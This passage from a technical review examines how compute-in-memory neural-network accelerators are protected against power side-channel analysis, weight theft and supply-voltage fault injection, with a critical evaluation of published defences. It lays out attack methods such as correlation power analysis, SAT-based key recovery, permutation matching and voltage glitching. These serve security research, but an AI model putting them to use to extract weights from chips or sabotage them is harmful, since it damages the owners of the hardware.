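*Make it Darker* (Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues, 2026), from the Delft group, gives detailed figures for a related defence. It protects a compute-in-memory design for binary networks, in which every weight and input is a single bit. The design uses a counter instead of an adder tree. The counter receives the products one at a time and advances whenever a product is 1. An ordinary counter does not change on a 0, which is easy to see in the power trace. The number of bits it flips when it advances also varies. Going from 3 to 4 flips three bits, while going from 4 to 5 flips one.

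The protected counter uses Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by one bit, and it moves on every product. It counts up for each 1 and alternates between counting up and down for the 0s, so each pair of 0s cancels out. If the number of 0s is odd, the circuit subtracts 1 at the end. For the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, the counter passes through 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. There are five 0s, so the circuit subtracts 1 and gets the correct answer, 3. A scrambling circuit also randomises the order in which products from eight memory banks reach the counter.

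Mir and colleagues tested the circuit on an FPGA. CPA recovered weights from the unprotected version with 4,500 traces but failed on the protected version with a million, and leakage stayed within the test's limits. In a 40-nanometre chip design, the defence adds 37% to the area and 51.2% to the power, with no added delay. A masked version they built for comparison adds 470% to the area and 683% to the power. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 0.48%, a loss that a Gray-code decoder would remove.

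These percentages refer to the circuit at the edge of the memory, which occupies only 498 square micrometres without protection. The overhead of both versions would be smaller as a share of a whole accelerator.

Their estimate of the shuffler's strength is too optimistic because it uses the probability that the entire order of 128 products repeats in two traces, which is (1/8)¹⁶. An attacker who targets one product needs only that product to fall in the same time slot, which has a probability of 1/8. Shuffling alone should therefore multiply the required traces by about 8² = 64. The new counter also lowered the average signal-to-noise ratio by 8.4 decibels, or a factor of about seven. If the number of traces rises in proportion to that drop, the attack would need 4,500 × 64 × 7, or about 2 million traces. This rough estimate suggests that a million traces may have been too few to find the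 limit of the defence.

Another Delft study supports the focus on the counter. *Periphery-Aware Power Side-Channel Hardening for Digital CIM-BNN Accelerators* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026) compared several counter designs. A counter in which each count flips the same number of bits and holds the same number of 1s, with a duplicate circuit to even out the power, worked better than traditional dual-rail logic, which represents every bit by a pair of complementary wires. The balanced comparators for analog converters use a similar idea.

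A low-overhead defence can also have weaknesses that its trace counts don't measure. MACPruning, by Ding and colleagues, skips some pixels at random during inference so that an attacker can't line up the traces or predict the partial sums. In theory, this exponentially increases the number of traces that CPA needs. *Double Strike* (2026) still broke the defence by exploiting a weakness in its implementation's control flow. A designer who adopts random skipping or shuffling should therefore also test the circuit that makes the random choices against attack.

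### Why a crossbar adds the shares back together

For their adder tree, Mir and colleagues suggest splitting each weight between two columns by adding a random number in one and subtracting it in the other. This would not hide the weight in an analog crossbar. The argument below is an inference from Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, not a published result.

Suppose one array stores W + R and another stores C − R, where W is the weight, R is a random number and C is a constant that keeps the conductance from becoming negative. The chip adds the two outputs and subtracts the part that comes from C. If it reads both arrays at once with the same input voltage, the supply current is proportional to

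(W + R) + (C − R) = W + C.

With W = 3 and C = 10, choosing R = 4 gives shares of 7 and 6, and choosing R = 9 gives 12 and 1, so the sum is 13 either way. The random number cancels in the supply current just as it does in the result, and an attacker can subtract C because it is the same for every weight.

Digital masking avoids this leak because it recombines shares with XOR rather than addition. The share bits 100 and 111 both represent 1, for example, but draw different currents. A crossbar recombines shares by adding their currents, and the supply line carries the same sum, so measuring the supply current can reveal the unmasked value.

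Boolean shares would not help an analog column either. For two bits, a XOR b = a + b − 2ab, and the last term contains the product of the two shares. A column can only add its cells' contributions, so some circuit would have to combine both shares before the sum.

Reading the two arrays one after the other keeps their currents separate but doubles the reading time. If R never changes, the attacker averages many traces of each reading, finds 7 and 6, and adds them. A slow measurement that covers both readings gives the sum, 13, directly.

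Changing R for every inference does not solve the problem, because W + R does not wrap around. If R is evenly spread between 0 and 10, its average is 5, so the first array's current averages 8 units for a weight of 3 and 9 units for a weight of 4. The mask only adds noise, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 units. If that were the only noise, about 400 traces for each weight would give a t-value of 4.5.

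Every change of R also means rewriting the resistive cells, which wear out after a limited number of writes. If they last for a million writes, a chip that runs a thousand inferences a second and changes its shares for every inference would wear out in less than 17 minutes. Changing the shares once every thousand inferences would extend its life to about 12 days, but would give the attacker a thousand traces to average under each mask.

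### Shares that wrap around

Wrapping the shares around would stop the averages from depending on the weight. If the arithmetic wraps at 16, then for any weight from 0 to 15, each share is evenly spread between 0 and 15 and averages 7.5, so the total of the two shares averages 15. The spread of the total still differs between weights. For W = 3, for example, the total is always 3 or 19.

The whole column sum has to fit below the wrapping point. A column of 256 cells with 4-bit weights and 1-bit inputs can reach 256 × 15 = 3,840, so the arithmetic must wrap at 4,096 or higher. Each share then needs 12 bits, or three 4-bit cells, so the two shares take six cells per weight instead of one. The chip would still have to rewrite those cells regularly.

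Static memory does not wear out this way, so charge-based arrays are better candidates. Suppose the chip measured in Ulm could rewrite one of its 256 rows per clock cycle. It needs eight cycles per filter position, so writing new shares at every position would make the computation 33 times as long. Writing them once per image would add less than 0.05% for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. But an attacker could then submit an image of a single colour and average up to 65,536 nearly identical computations within one trace.

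A designer could also mask only the inputs, which avoids rewriting any cells. The chip would split each input into two random shares that sum to it with wraparound, send them through the array one after the other, and add the results digitally. Each row would be on half the time on average, whatever the real input. Many of the attacks on weights require switching off all the rows but one, and an attacker who chooses the inputs could no longer do that. With 8-bit inputs, the column total can reach 979,200, so each share needs 20 bits. Processing both shares takes 40 cycles instead of eight, and each input vector needs 256 × 20 = 5,120 random bits.

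Analog errors are the main obstacle. Without masking, an error of one unit in the cycle for the highest input bit changes the total by 128, which a network can usually tolerate. With 20-bit shares, the same error changes it by 524,288, half the range. The converters would have to resolve all 3,841 levels for this column without error.

The closest published scheme in the review by Lee and colleagues keeps the shares on separate hardware. The compute-in-memory accelerator stores only one share of each weight, and a secure processor computes with the other share and combines the results. The scheme is meant to stop someone from reading the weights out of the memory cells, but it should also help against power analysis, because an attacker who averages the array's current learns only that array's share. The cells therefore never need rewriting. However, the scheme doubles the number of computations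 and runs half of them on the kind of digital processor the analog array was supposed to replace. That processor would also need protection against power analysis.

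## Storing the weights scrambled or encrypted

Masking and balanced converters protect the weights while a chip is running, but resistive and magnetic cells keep their weights when the power is off. A thief who steals the chip may then be able to read them directly from the array. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2019) described this threat in *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption*. Several designs therefore store the weights scrambled or encrypted and correct for this during the computation. In most tests, a network copied from the stored weights without the key did no better than guessing. Scrambling or encryption protects the weights in storage but not while the chip is in use, because a working chip applies its key to every input, including those from a thief.

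### Decrypting before use

A conventional computer can keep its memory encrypted and decrypt data on the way to the processor. An analog array computes with the physical state of its cells, so the chip would have to write the decrypted weights into the cells before using them and write the encrypted ones back afterwards. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *TDPP*, object that this takes time and energy, wears out the cells and leaves the weights readable while the chip uses them. A thief could use a side channel to learn which layer is running, cut the power at that moment and read the layer's decrypted weights.

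A designer can reduce the wear only by leaving the weights exposed for longer. Rewriting the cells for every inference would soon wear them out, as it would with changing masks. If a cell survives a million writes, a chip that decrypts its weights only at start-up and encrypts them again at shutdown, ten times a day, would last more than a century. But its weights are readable whenever it is running, and a thief who cuts the power prevents the re-encryption.

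Cai and colleagues encrypt only some of the weights, which shortens the process. Zou and colleagues point out that the chip must still rewrite some cells and that a short window remains.

### Permuting rows and columns

Zou and colleagues change where each weight is stored, so the chip never has to rewrite the weights. *TDPP* (two-dimensional permutation-based protection) permutes both the rows and the columns of the weight matrix, whereas earlier schemes permuted only one or the other. The chip reorders its inputs to match before they enter the array and restores the order of the outputs afterwards.

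In the following example, the first row moves to second place, the second to third and the third to first. The columns move in the same way.

| | Original weights | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5, 1, 0 | 6, 1, 0 |
| Row 2 | 2, 4, 3 | 0, 5, 1 |
| Row 3 | 1, 0, 6 | 3, 2, 4 |

With inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the original columns output 12, 9 and 24. A thief who copies the stored matrix and applies the same inputs gets 15, 17 and 14. If each output stands for a class, the thief's copy picks the second class instead of the third. A chip with the key rearranges the inputs to 3, 1 and 2, gets 24, 12 and 9 from the array, and restores the order to 12, 9 and 24.

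The permutation circuit is a Benes network, a grid of small switches that each pass two signals straight through or swap them. Rearranging 256 signals takes 1,920 switches, and each needs one bit of the key. Sixteen smaller networks of 16 signals need only 896 switches, but each row can then move only within its group of 16. The key comes from a PUF that uses the random values in the chip's volatile buffer memory at start-up. The chip holds the key in volatile memory too, so the key disappears when the power goes off.

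Zou and colleagues simulated four networks that sort small colour photographs into ten classes. The unprotected networks were between 79.9% and 93.3% accurate, and permutation with the correct key does not change this. Without the key, accuracy fell to about 10%, the rate for guessing, except at the weakest setting, which only swapped neighbours and used one key for every layer. At that setting, one stolen network still reached 24.8%.

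In a system with one permutation circuit for the whole chip, the protection added less than 0.16% to the area and 0.26% to the power, relative to crossbars with 8-bit cells. These figures exclude the circuit that generates the key. The simulations also omitted wire resistance and cell errors.

Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, ran transistor-level simulations of a simpler version, in which a keyed permutor rearranges only the inputs. For an array of 256 by 128 cells in a 45-nanometre process, they report 5.5% more delay, 9.8% more power and 2.34% more transistors. Because the circuit draws more power for longer, each operation uses about 16% more energy.

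The current in the columns also fell by 8.8%. The chip could correct a uniform drop by rescaling its outputs, but a drop that varied between rows would distort the weights. Rahman and Burleson simulated predefined weights instead of a trained network, so their results do not show how much this matters and include no accuracy figures with or without the key. They also did not test any attack.

They put the number of possible keys at about 2¹⁰⁹ for a 128 by 128 array, using what they call triplet swaps. That matches 42 groups of three rows with six possible orders each, since 6⁴² ≈ 2¹⁰⁹. If the circuit works this way, each input can reach only three rows, and a thief who could test the groups separately would need at most 42 × 6 = 252 trials.

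Later designs scramble individual bits. *A Lightweight PUF-Based Weights Obfuscation Technique for Secure In-Memory AI Inference* (Parrini, Kar and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that changes the order of significance of each weight's bits, so a cell that should count as 8 might appear to count as 1. Shift registers controlled by a PUF correct the results during the computation. The design adds less than 3% to the area. According to the abstract, it withstood every attack its designers tried, though the abstract does not identify those attacks.

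OmniGuard, a framework from Peking University, shuffles bits through Benes networks and uses AES to encrypt data that leave the chip. RRAM-Info's *Peking University researchers develop OmniGuard* reports overheads of 5% in energy and 3% in area.

### Flipping signs with a PUF key

Binarized networks, whose weights and inputs are all +1 or −1, allow another transformation. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, 2025) combines permutation with inversion, which flips the sign of every weight in a row or column. The PUF supplies one bit for each row or column, which determines whether it is flipped.

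If the chip flips a row, it also flips that row's input, and the product stays the same because (−W) × (−X) = W × X. Flipping a column instead reverses the sign of its sum, so the chip has to adjust the threshold and flip the result. For a flipped column, the new threshold is

B* = −B + 2,

where B is the original threshold. The 2 settles ties. Suppose the column's weights are +1, −1, +1 and +1, the inputs are +1, +1, +1 and −1, and the threshold is 0. The sum is 0, and since a tie counts as +1, the correct output is +1. The flipped column also adds up to 0. With an unadjusted threshold of 0 it would again give +1, which the chip would flip to −1, the wrong answer. With the threshold at 2, the column gives −1 and the chip correctly flips it to +1.

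On handwritten digits, the network's accuracy was 96.74% with the key and between 7.7% and 13.3% without it. Scrambling any one of the three layers was enough to cause this drop. These results come from software that does not model the errors of real cells. Based on their earlier work, Rajendran and colleagues estimate the added power at less than 1%, because the extra circuits contain only simple gates and are small next to the comparators that read the columns.

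They describe the method as a very special case of fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. The description fits the arithmetic but overstates the security. Standard homomorphic encryption relies on mathematical problems researchers believe are hard, whereas this method only works if the attacker doesn't know which rows or columns have moved or changed sign.

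It also needs a long key. Protecting the rows of the first layer takes 784 bits for the signs and 392 for the swaps. Rajendran and colleagues suggest generating a shorter response with the PUF and stretching it with a key derivation function. *PUFiM* criticises earlier lightweight encryption schemes for leaving the origin of their keys unclear and unprotected. Overhead figures that leave out the PUF similarly omit the hardware that generates the key. Building the extra hardware from the array itself can save area. *A Monolithic Reconfigurable RRAM CIM Array* (2025) combines a cipher, a PUF, a random number generator and the network's multiplication in one resistive array, which reduces the area by 69.1%.

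### Decrypting inside the array

The 2025 preprint *Physically unclonable memristor-based compute-in-memory chip for secure AI*, by Chen, Han and colleagues, describes a resistive chip, built in a 28-nanometre process, that decrypts its weights while it multiplies. The chip uses two digital keys. A sign key determines the direction of the voltage pulses that drive each pair of cells, and a value key sets the gate voltages of the transistors in series with the memristors.

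The value key works because the current through a cell depends on the transistor as well as the memristor. Suppose the memristor's resistance is 20 kiloohms and the right gate voltage sets the transistor's to 5 kiloohms, for a total of 25 kiloohms, or a conductance of 40 microsiemens. If the wrong gate voltage raises the transistor's resistance to 30 kiloohms, the total becomes 50 kiloohms and the conductance drops to 20 microsiemens, which halves the current. With a memristor of 1,000 kiloohms, the same wrong voltage would change the current by only about 2.5%. Chen and colleagues therefore use the value key only where the gate voltage changes the current substantially.

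Random differences between the transistors serve as a third, analog key. During programming, the chip measures the current through each memristor and its transistor together and adjusts the memristor until the pair gives the intended weight, so each memristor compensates for its own transistor. If a thief copies the memristor's 20 kiloohms to another chip, where the transistor has 7 kiloohms instead of 5, the conductance is about 37 microsiemens instead of 40, and such errors add up along a column.

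In measurements, the chip's weighted sums had large errors when either digital key was wrong. A second chip made large errors even with the right digital keys, because its transistors differed. In a demonstration, the original chip sorted heart signals into five classes. According to the abstract of *Physically unclonable memristor-based compute-in-memory chip for secure AI*, a clone's accuracy stayed below 40% even when the attacker had both the digital keys and the encrypted weights. Guessing among five equally common classes would give 20% accuracy, so a clone near 40% would retain some useful information. A thief with a few labelled heart signals might be able to retrain it.

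The chip performed 3.20 trillion operations per second per watt, and Chen and colleagues estimate that each classification uses 14.6 nanojoules. In the abstract, they report a more than thousandfold reduction in power compared with conventional digital platforms. That figure reflects the efficiency of analog computing, not the energy added by encryption. To measure the added energy, a designer would need to compare the chip with an otherwise identical one that stores its weights unencrypted.

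The analog key protects against copying the memristor states, but not necessarily against measuring the finished weights. The programming procedure measures each memristor and transistor together, with the digital keys applied. A thief who had the original chip, its digital keys and access to the programming mode could take the same measurements and program another chip to match. A product would therefore have to disable this mode permanently or require authentication to use it. The demonstration system also sends the digital keys from a computer to the chip, and an attacker might intercept them on the way.

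### Finding the key from the stored weights

Accuracy without the key shows whether a direct copy works, but not how hard the key is to find. The number of possible keys is not a much better measure. RePACK, another design from Peking University, scrambles its data with a PUF on the same chip. The university puts the complexity of undoing this at 5.77 × 10⁷⁵ for an array of 128 columns, while Chen and colleagues' comparison table gives 2.4 × 10³⁷ for the same design. Both numbers are too large for a thief to try every possibility, but they don't apply if the thief can work out the key one part at a time.

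Zou and colleagues tested that approach with a small image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 49% when they permuted 25 of the first layer's 75 rows, to 28% with 50 rows and to 20% with all 75. If a designer scrambles only this layer, a thief can therefore tell from the accuracy that a partial guess is right.

Scrambling every layer removes most of this feedback. When all the layers shared one key, accuracy rose noticeably only after the attacker had guessed at least 74% of it correctly. With a separate key for each layer, accuracy rose only when all the keys were correct. These results support scrambling the whole network, even though scrambling one layer is enough to make a direct copy useless.

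Encrypting only a few weights also leaves the network open to partial recovery. *SNNGX* (2024) protects spiking networks on resistive hardware by flipping selected bits. Encrypting 17 of the 1,152 weights in one layer lowered a gesture recogniser's accuracy to 9.1%. In the worst case, however, recovering five bits of the key restored accuracy to 40%. Encrypting 22 bits made the network more robust.

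A designer must also keep the permutations of neighbouring layers from cancelling out. In the 3-by-3 example, the rows and columns moved in the same way. If every layer did this, the outputs of each stored layer would already be in the right order for the rows of the next. A thief would only need to find the order of the network's first inputs and last outputs, even though a direct copy would still have an accuracy near 10%. *TDPP* reuses one key for rows and columns to save storage. It also reverses the list of outputs before and after permuting it, which should make the row and column orders differ for most keys.

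Many commercial networks are public models that a company has adapted to its own task, so a thief can compare the scrambled weights with the public ones. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes an attack that matches scrambled columns with those of the public model. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) extends the idea to a scheme that also rescales the weights and adds a mask. This attack recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the permutation for six combinations of model and task, without querying the protected model.

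Both papers concern language models that run on a graphics processor while a secure part of the main processor holds the key. An analog array would give the thief less precise weights, but permutation alone should still be easy to undo. Moving the columns does not change which values a row contains, so the stored row 0, 5, 1 in the example must come from the original row 5, 1, 0. With 256 values in each row, small changes from retraining and some errors in reading the cells should not prevent a match. Nobody appears to have tested this on an analog chip. Until someone does, designers should not rely on permutation to protect a network adapted from a public model.

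### When the thief has a working chip

All these schemes must produce correct outputs for their owner, which limits what they can hide from power analysis. In the 3-by-3 example, the original columns deliver 12, 9 and 24, and the protected columns deliver 24, 12 and 9. Both sets add up to 45, so the array draws the same total current for the same input with or without permutation. Row inversion has the same limit, because flipping a weight and its input together leaves the current through that pair of cells unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' chip, the keys restore the intended weights during the multiplication, so the column currents should reflect those weights too.

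A thief who combines power measurements with a copy of the stored cells can learn more than from either alone. The stored rows in the example add up to 7, 6 and 9. If the thief switches on only the first input and the current corresponds to 6, the first input must go to the second stored row. The thief can locate the other inputs with two more measurements. In an array with 256 rows, some totals would be nearly equal, but the thief could average repeated traces or switch on several inputs together to tell them apart. This attack is an inference from how the array adds currents, and none of the papers tests it.

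It would be especially damaging if all the layers shared one key, as they do in the lowest-overhead version of *TDPP*. A first layer that used all 256 rows would reveal the complete permutation, but the first layer of an image network often uses far fewer rows and would reveal only part of it.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) demonstrates a similar attack on protected language models. The secure processor permutes each input and adds noise from a small set of precomputed patterns. The attacker first learns those patterns, then submits inputs with a single nonzero entry to see where each entry ends up. Repeating this layer by layer recovers all the permutations and, with them, the model's weights. This attacker sees the permuted data directly, whereas a thief with an analog chip would have to infer that data from the power trace.

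An attacker may be able to break scrambling through queries alone. CiMSAT, which Sorrentino and colleagues summarise, attacks hardware scrambling in compute-in-memory designs with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Such an attack normally rules out wrong keys by querying a working chip. The solver finds an input for which the remaining candidate keys would produce different outputs, and the chip's actual output eliminates some of them. CiMSAT adapts this method to tolerate the errors of analog computation.

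Its designers tested 176 configurations based on 14 scrambling techniques. They undid the scrambling in 90% of these within 1,000 seconds and in 98% within about a day, and the recovered networks classified images with high accuracy. Sorrentino and colleagues conclude that scrambling with a fixed key is not enough on its own. This is the most direct test of the schemes' shared claim, and it suggests that accelerator designers should treat scrambling mainly as protection for a chip that a thief cannot run.

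The papers that propose the schemes mostly test other attacks, and none of the tests described here measures the supply current of a working chip to recover its weights or key. Zou and colleagues tested guessing all or part of the key. They acknowledge that anyone who sees the data entering and leaving the permutation circuit can easily find the key. They leave side channels to other countermeasures, such as fake cycles or added noise. Rajendran and colleagues assume that the attacker can never access the PUF or its responses. The tests in Chen and colleagues' supplement use wrong keys and a second chip.

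An attacker could also target the key circuit. A permutation circuit is digital and processes inputs that the attacker may know, so the attacker could use CPA to test the settings of a few switches at a time instead of guessing all 1,920 bits together. Masking the circuit should add little power because the circuit is so small. Masking multiplied the energy of MIT's digital macro by 13. If it did the same to the key circuit's power, the 0.26% overhead in *TDPP* would rise to only about 3.4% of the crossbars' power. But even with the key circuit masked, the current through the array would still depend on the weights.

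A designer who wants to protect the weights in use must therefore combine scrambling with another defence. Balancing each pair of cells to a constant total conductance would complement permutation, because the thief could no longer recognise a row by its current. Limiting the thief's control over the inputs would also help. Neither measure hides the order and size of the layers. *Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* inferred both from simulated power traces, assuming that the chip could block access to its stored weights.

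A thief can also use the network's outputs to train an equivalent network. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) describes a defence in which repeated reading gradually changes the memristors' resistance, so the network degrades before the thief can collect enough outputs. But the owner's queries degrade it as well. If copying the network takes a million queries, a camera that classifies one image a second would reach that number in less than 12 days. Limiting the query rate or giving less detailed outputs would be less disruptive for the owner.

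### Watermarks and proof of ownership

A watermark helps an owner show that a suspicious chip contains stolen material, but it does not prevent theft. Rahman and Burleson add two columns to the array and store a fixed pattern in them instead of network weights. The owner applies voltages and checks whether these columns produce the expected currents. The designer can make the columns hard to find by placing them anywhere in the array and making their activity resemble that of ordinary columns.

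If the owner can check the cells individually, the pattern could be strong evidence. Two columns of 256 two-state cells hold 512 bits, and an unrelated chip would match about half of them. Even if a tenth of the cells had changed since programming, the remaining 460 or so matches would be far too many to be a coincidence. The owner would also need to prove that the pattern existed before the dispute, for example with a record deposited beforehand.

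This evidence exists only if the thief copies the whole array. The watermark columns do not affect the network's outputs, so a thief who has reconstructed the network can find them by removing one column at a time in software and checking whether the outputs change. A thief who transfers only the useful columns to another chip, or trains a new network on the stolen chip's outputs, does not copy the watermark. A mark embedded in the network's own weights is harder to remove without damaging the network, but a network trained only on the outputs may still lack it.

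## Hardening spiking neuron circuits

In a spiking design, analog neurons replace the converters. An attacker who disturbs their power supply can change when they fire, and one who only measures the supply current can tell when their synapses (the weighted connections that feed them) are active. Most of the defences add little overhead, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from simulation.

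### A threshold that follows the supply

*Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures* (2022) is the founding study on power-supply attacks. Nagarajan, Li and colleagues simulated two common neuron circuits in a 65-nanometre process with a 1-volt supply. In the axon hillock neuron, the input current charges a capacitor until its voltage flips an inverter, a simple logic gate that switches at roughly half its supply voltage. The voltage-amplifier neuron compares the capacitor's voltage with a reference that two resistors derive from the supply. Both neurons normally fire at 0.5 volts.

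Ignoring leaks, a neuron with capacitance C, threshold V and input current I fires after

t = C · V / I.

With a capacitance of 1 picofarad and a current of 200 nanoamperes, the axon hillock neuron takes 2.5 microseconds to reach its threshold and fire. When the supply drops to 0.8 volts, the threshold falls by 17.9%, to about 0.41 volts, and the neuron fires too early, after 2.05 microseconds. At 1.2 volts, the threshold rises by 16.8% and the neuron fires late. The other neuron's threshold moves by almost the same amounts.

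The current driver, which turns incoming spikes into current pulses, also depends on the supply voltage. Its pulses shrank from 200 to 136 nanoamperes at 0.8 volts and grew to 264 nanoamperes at 1.2 volts. With the weaker pulses and an unchanged threshold, the axon hillock neuron took 53.7% longer to fire.

If the driver and the neuron share a supply, the two effects partly cancel. By the formula, reaching 0.41 volts with 136 nanoamperes takes 3 microseconds, so the axon hillock neuron fires about 20% late instead of 18% early. The voltage-amplifier neuron fires about 5% early when the simulated driver effect (14.5% late) and threshold effect (17% early) are combined. Stabilising only the driver would therefore make that neuron more sensitive to a supply dip.

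### How much accuracy a glitch costs

Nagarajan and colleagues then applied these shifts to a software model of a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has 100 excitatory neurons. Each receives every pixel and drives its own inhibitory neuron, which suppresses all the other excitatory neurons. The network learns by adjusting each weight according to the time between spikes at its two ends. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy for each part of the network.

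| What the attacker changes | Largest change tested | Worst loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each input spike | 30% | 1.9% |
| Distance from reset voltage to threshold, both layers | 50% | 2.7% |
| Threshold, excitatory layer | 20% | 7.32% |
| Threshold, inhibitory layer | 20% | 84.52% |
| Threshold, both layers | 20% | 85.65% |
| Supply of the whole system | 20% | 84.93% |

The losses must be relative, because the undisturbed network was only 75.92% accurate. A loss of 85.65% leaves an accuracy of about 10.9%, close to guessing among ten digits. Changing the whole system's power supply requires only access to the power input, while the attacks on single layers require a laser and knowledge of the layout.

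The 85.65% figure probably overstates the effect of a supply glitch. The software model uses voltages like those of biological neurons. An excitatory neuron resets to −60 millivolts and fires at −52, so its voltage has to rise by 8 millivolts. A 20% change in the threshold value is 10.4 millivolts, more than the entire rise. Lowering the threshold to −62.4 millivolts puts it below the reset voltage, so the neuron fires after every reset without any input. Raising it to −41.6 millivolts more than doubles the required rise.

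In the voltage-amplifier circuit, the capacitor resets to 0 volts, so an 18% lower threshold shortens the rise by only 18%. The second row of the table, which changes the rise itself, matches this effect more closely, and even a 50% change in that row caused a loss of no more than 2.7%. The paper attributes the 84.93% loss to this milder kind of change as well, but that figure also appears in a shorter version of the study, *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* (Nagarajan, Li and colleagues, 2022), which tests only changes to the threshold value, so the figure probably has the same problem.

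The 1.9% is uncertain too. To imitate weaker input spikes, the researchers varied a parameter that they define in a table as the step by which a neuron's threshold adapts, so the simulation may not have weakened the input.

These tests disturbed the network while it was learning. Disturbing both layers for only a quarter of the training reduced accuracy by 32%. The same test on the excitatory layer alone reduced it by 28%, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.32% in the table for a disturbance that lasted throughout training. Such an attack could do lasting damage to a chip that learns in the field. A chip that only runs a trained network keeps its weights, so it should recover once the supply returns to normal, but the study gives no separate results for that case.

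### Steadier drivers and thresholds

The simplest defence changes only the training settings. Halving the learning rate, shortening the time window for weight changes or using 150 neurons per layer recovered 30% to 47% of the accuracy losses of 1.9% and 2.7%, a gain of less than one percentage point. With 400 neurons per layer, however, average accuracy under attack fell by 17.18%.

A supply-independent driver uses an amplifier to hold the voltage across a resistor at a fixed reference, so the current equals the reference voltage divided by the resistance even if the supply voltage changes. For example, 0.2 volts across 1 megohm gives 200 nanoamperes. This driver uses 3% more power than the old one, but it adds hardly any area because the neurons' capacitors take up most of the space.

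The threshold also needs a fixed reference. For the voltage-amplifier neuron, Nagarajan and colleagues propose a bandgap reference, a circuit whose output barely changes with supply voltage or temperature. They cite a design that varies by ±0.56%, which would reduce the accuracy loss to about zero. The reference adds 65% to the area of their 200-neuron network, equivalent to the area of 130 neurons. If one reference could serve 20,000 neurons, the overhead would fall to 0.65%.

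The cited design achieves this stability for supplies between 0.85 and 1 volt, but the attacks range from 0.8 to 1.2 volts. A designer would need either a reference that is stable across the whole attack range or a circuit that shuts the chip down when the supply leaves the reference's stable range. The study also considers only steady supply voltages. A reference that is stable at a constant 0.85 volts may still jump during a sudden dip, so a designer would also need to test it with fast glitches.

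The axon hillock neuron has no reference input, so the researchers replaced its first inverter with a comparator that has one. This increases power consumption by 11%. They call the added area negligible, but apparently don't count the bandgap reference that the comparator needs. They give no accuracy figure for this version.

The other option for this neuron is to widen one transistor in the first inverter. With the wider transistor, the threshold at 0.8 volts fell by 5.23% instead of about 18%, and the accuracy loss dropped from 85.65% to 3.49%. The change increases power by 25% and adds almost no area. That is more than twice the extra power of the comparator, and part of the threshold shift remains, so the main advantage of widening the transistor is that it needs no reference.

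The result is also surprising. In the standard simplified model, an inverter switches at

V = (V_n + r · (V_supply − V_p)) / (1 + r),

where V_n and V_p are the turn-on voltages of its lower and upper transistors and r grows with the width of the upper one. With both turn-on voltages at 0.4 volts and r = 1, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4 volts when the supply drops from 1 to 0.8. That is a fall of 20%, close to the simulated value. With r = 2 it falls from 0.533 to 0.4 volts, or 25%. Widening the upper transistor, as the researchers did, should therefore make the neuron more sensitive to the supply. Their detailed simulation may include effects that this model omits, but a designer should repeat it before spending 25% more power.

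### A dummy neuron that detects glitches

Detecting an attack adds less overhead than hardening the circuit against it. Nagarajan and colleagues add one dummy neuron to each layer and constantly feed it the same pulses, so its firing rate depends on the supply voltage, not the data. In their simulation, a change in the supply voltage altered the number of spikes in 100 milliseconds by at least 10%. The dummy neurons add about 1% to both area and power.

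The researchers note that the method detects only local changes, such as those from a laser. This is probably because the chip compares the dummy neurons with one another, and a dip in the whole supply affects them all equally. Comparing each count with a stored value could solve this if the chip has a clock that the attacker cannot slow down. The dummy neuron would also need a supply-independent driver. Otherwise, the driver and threshold effects in a voltage-amplifier neuron could partly cancel, leaving a change of about 5%, below the 10% change that the researchers observed.

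Short glitches are harder to detect. If the supply drops for 1 millisecond and the neuron fires 18% faster during that time, the count over 100 milliseconds changes by only about 0.2%. A shorter counting period helps, but it must still cover about ten spikes to detect a 10% change. The dummy neuron's pulses average 100 nanoamperes, so a 1-picofarad neuron needs at least 5 microseconds per spike, or 50 microseconds for ten. The 10-picofarad capacitor in the voltage-amplifier neuron raises this minimum to 500 microseconds.

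Real glitches can be far shorter. Sapui corrupted data in a commercial magnetic memory chip with supply voltage dips of 10 to 80 nanoseconds, timed to coincide with writes. The errors remained after the power was switched off and on. The adjacent processor's supply voltage moved by less than 20 millivolts, so a monitor there would probably have missed the attack.

The experiment targeted encryption keys, but a chip that keeps its weights in such memory has the same weakness when it writes them. If an attack corrupted those writes, hardened neurons would compute correctly but with the wrong weights. Sapui's countermeasures include a monitor on the memory's own supply, a check of the stored value after every write, and random variation in write timing. A dummy neuron could not replace the monitor or reveal a Trojan that makes another neuron fire permanently.

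### Heat from a neighbouring tenant

An attacker who shares a chip with other customers may be able to disturb their results without tampering with the power supply. *PHANTOM* (Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a resistive accelerator on which several tenants run networks in separate tiles. A malicious tenant makes its own tiles draw as much power as possible, which heats the neighbouring tiles and changes the conductance of their cells.

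For the cells that conduct best, the simulation uses

G_on(T) = (20 − 0.1 · (T − 300)) · G_off,

where T is the temperature in kelvins and G_off the lowest conductance, which the model treats as constant. A rise of 25 kelvins from 300 lowers G_on by 12.5%. If every active cell in a column lost that much, a spiking neuron at the end of the column would fire about 14% late, however stable its threshold. *PHANTOM* does not simulate spiking neurons, so this is an inference from the charging formula.

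Measurements on a fabricated array partly support the model. Between 300 and 400 kelvins, the high conductance fell from 190 to 150 nanosiemens, and the ratio of high to low conductance fell by 40%, compared with 50% in the model. But the low conductance rose from 15 to 20 nanosiemens instead of staying constant.

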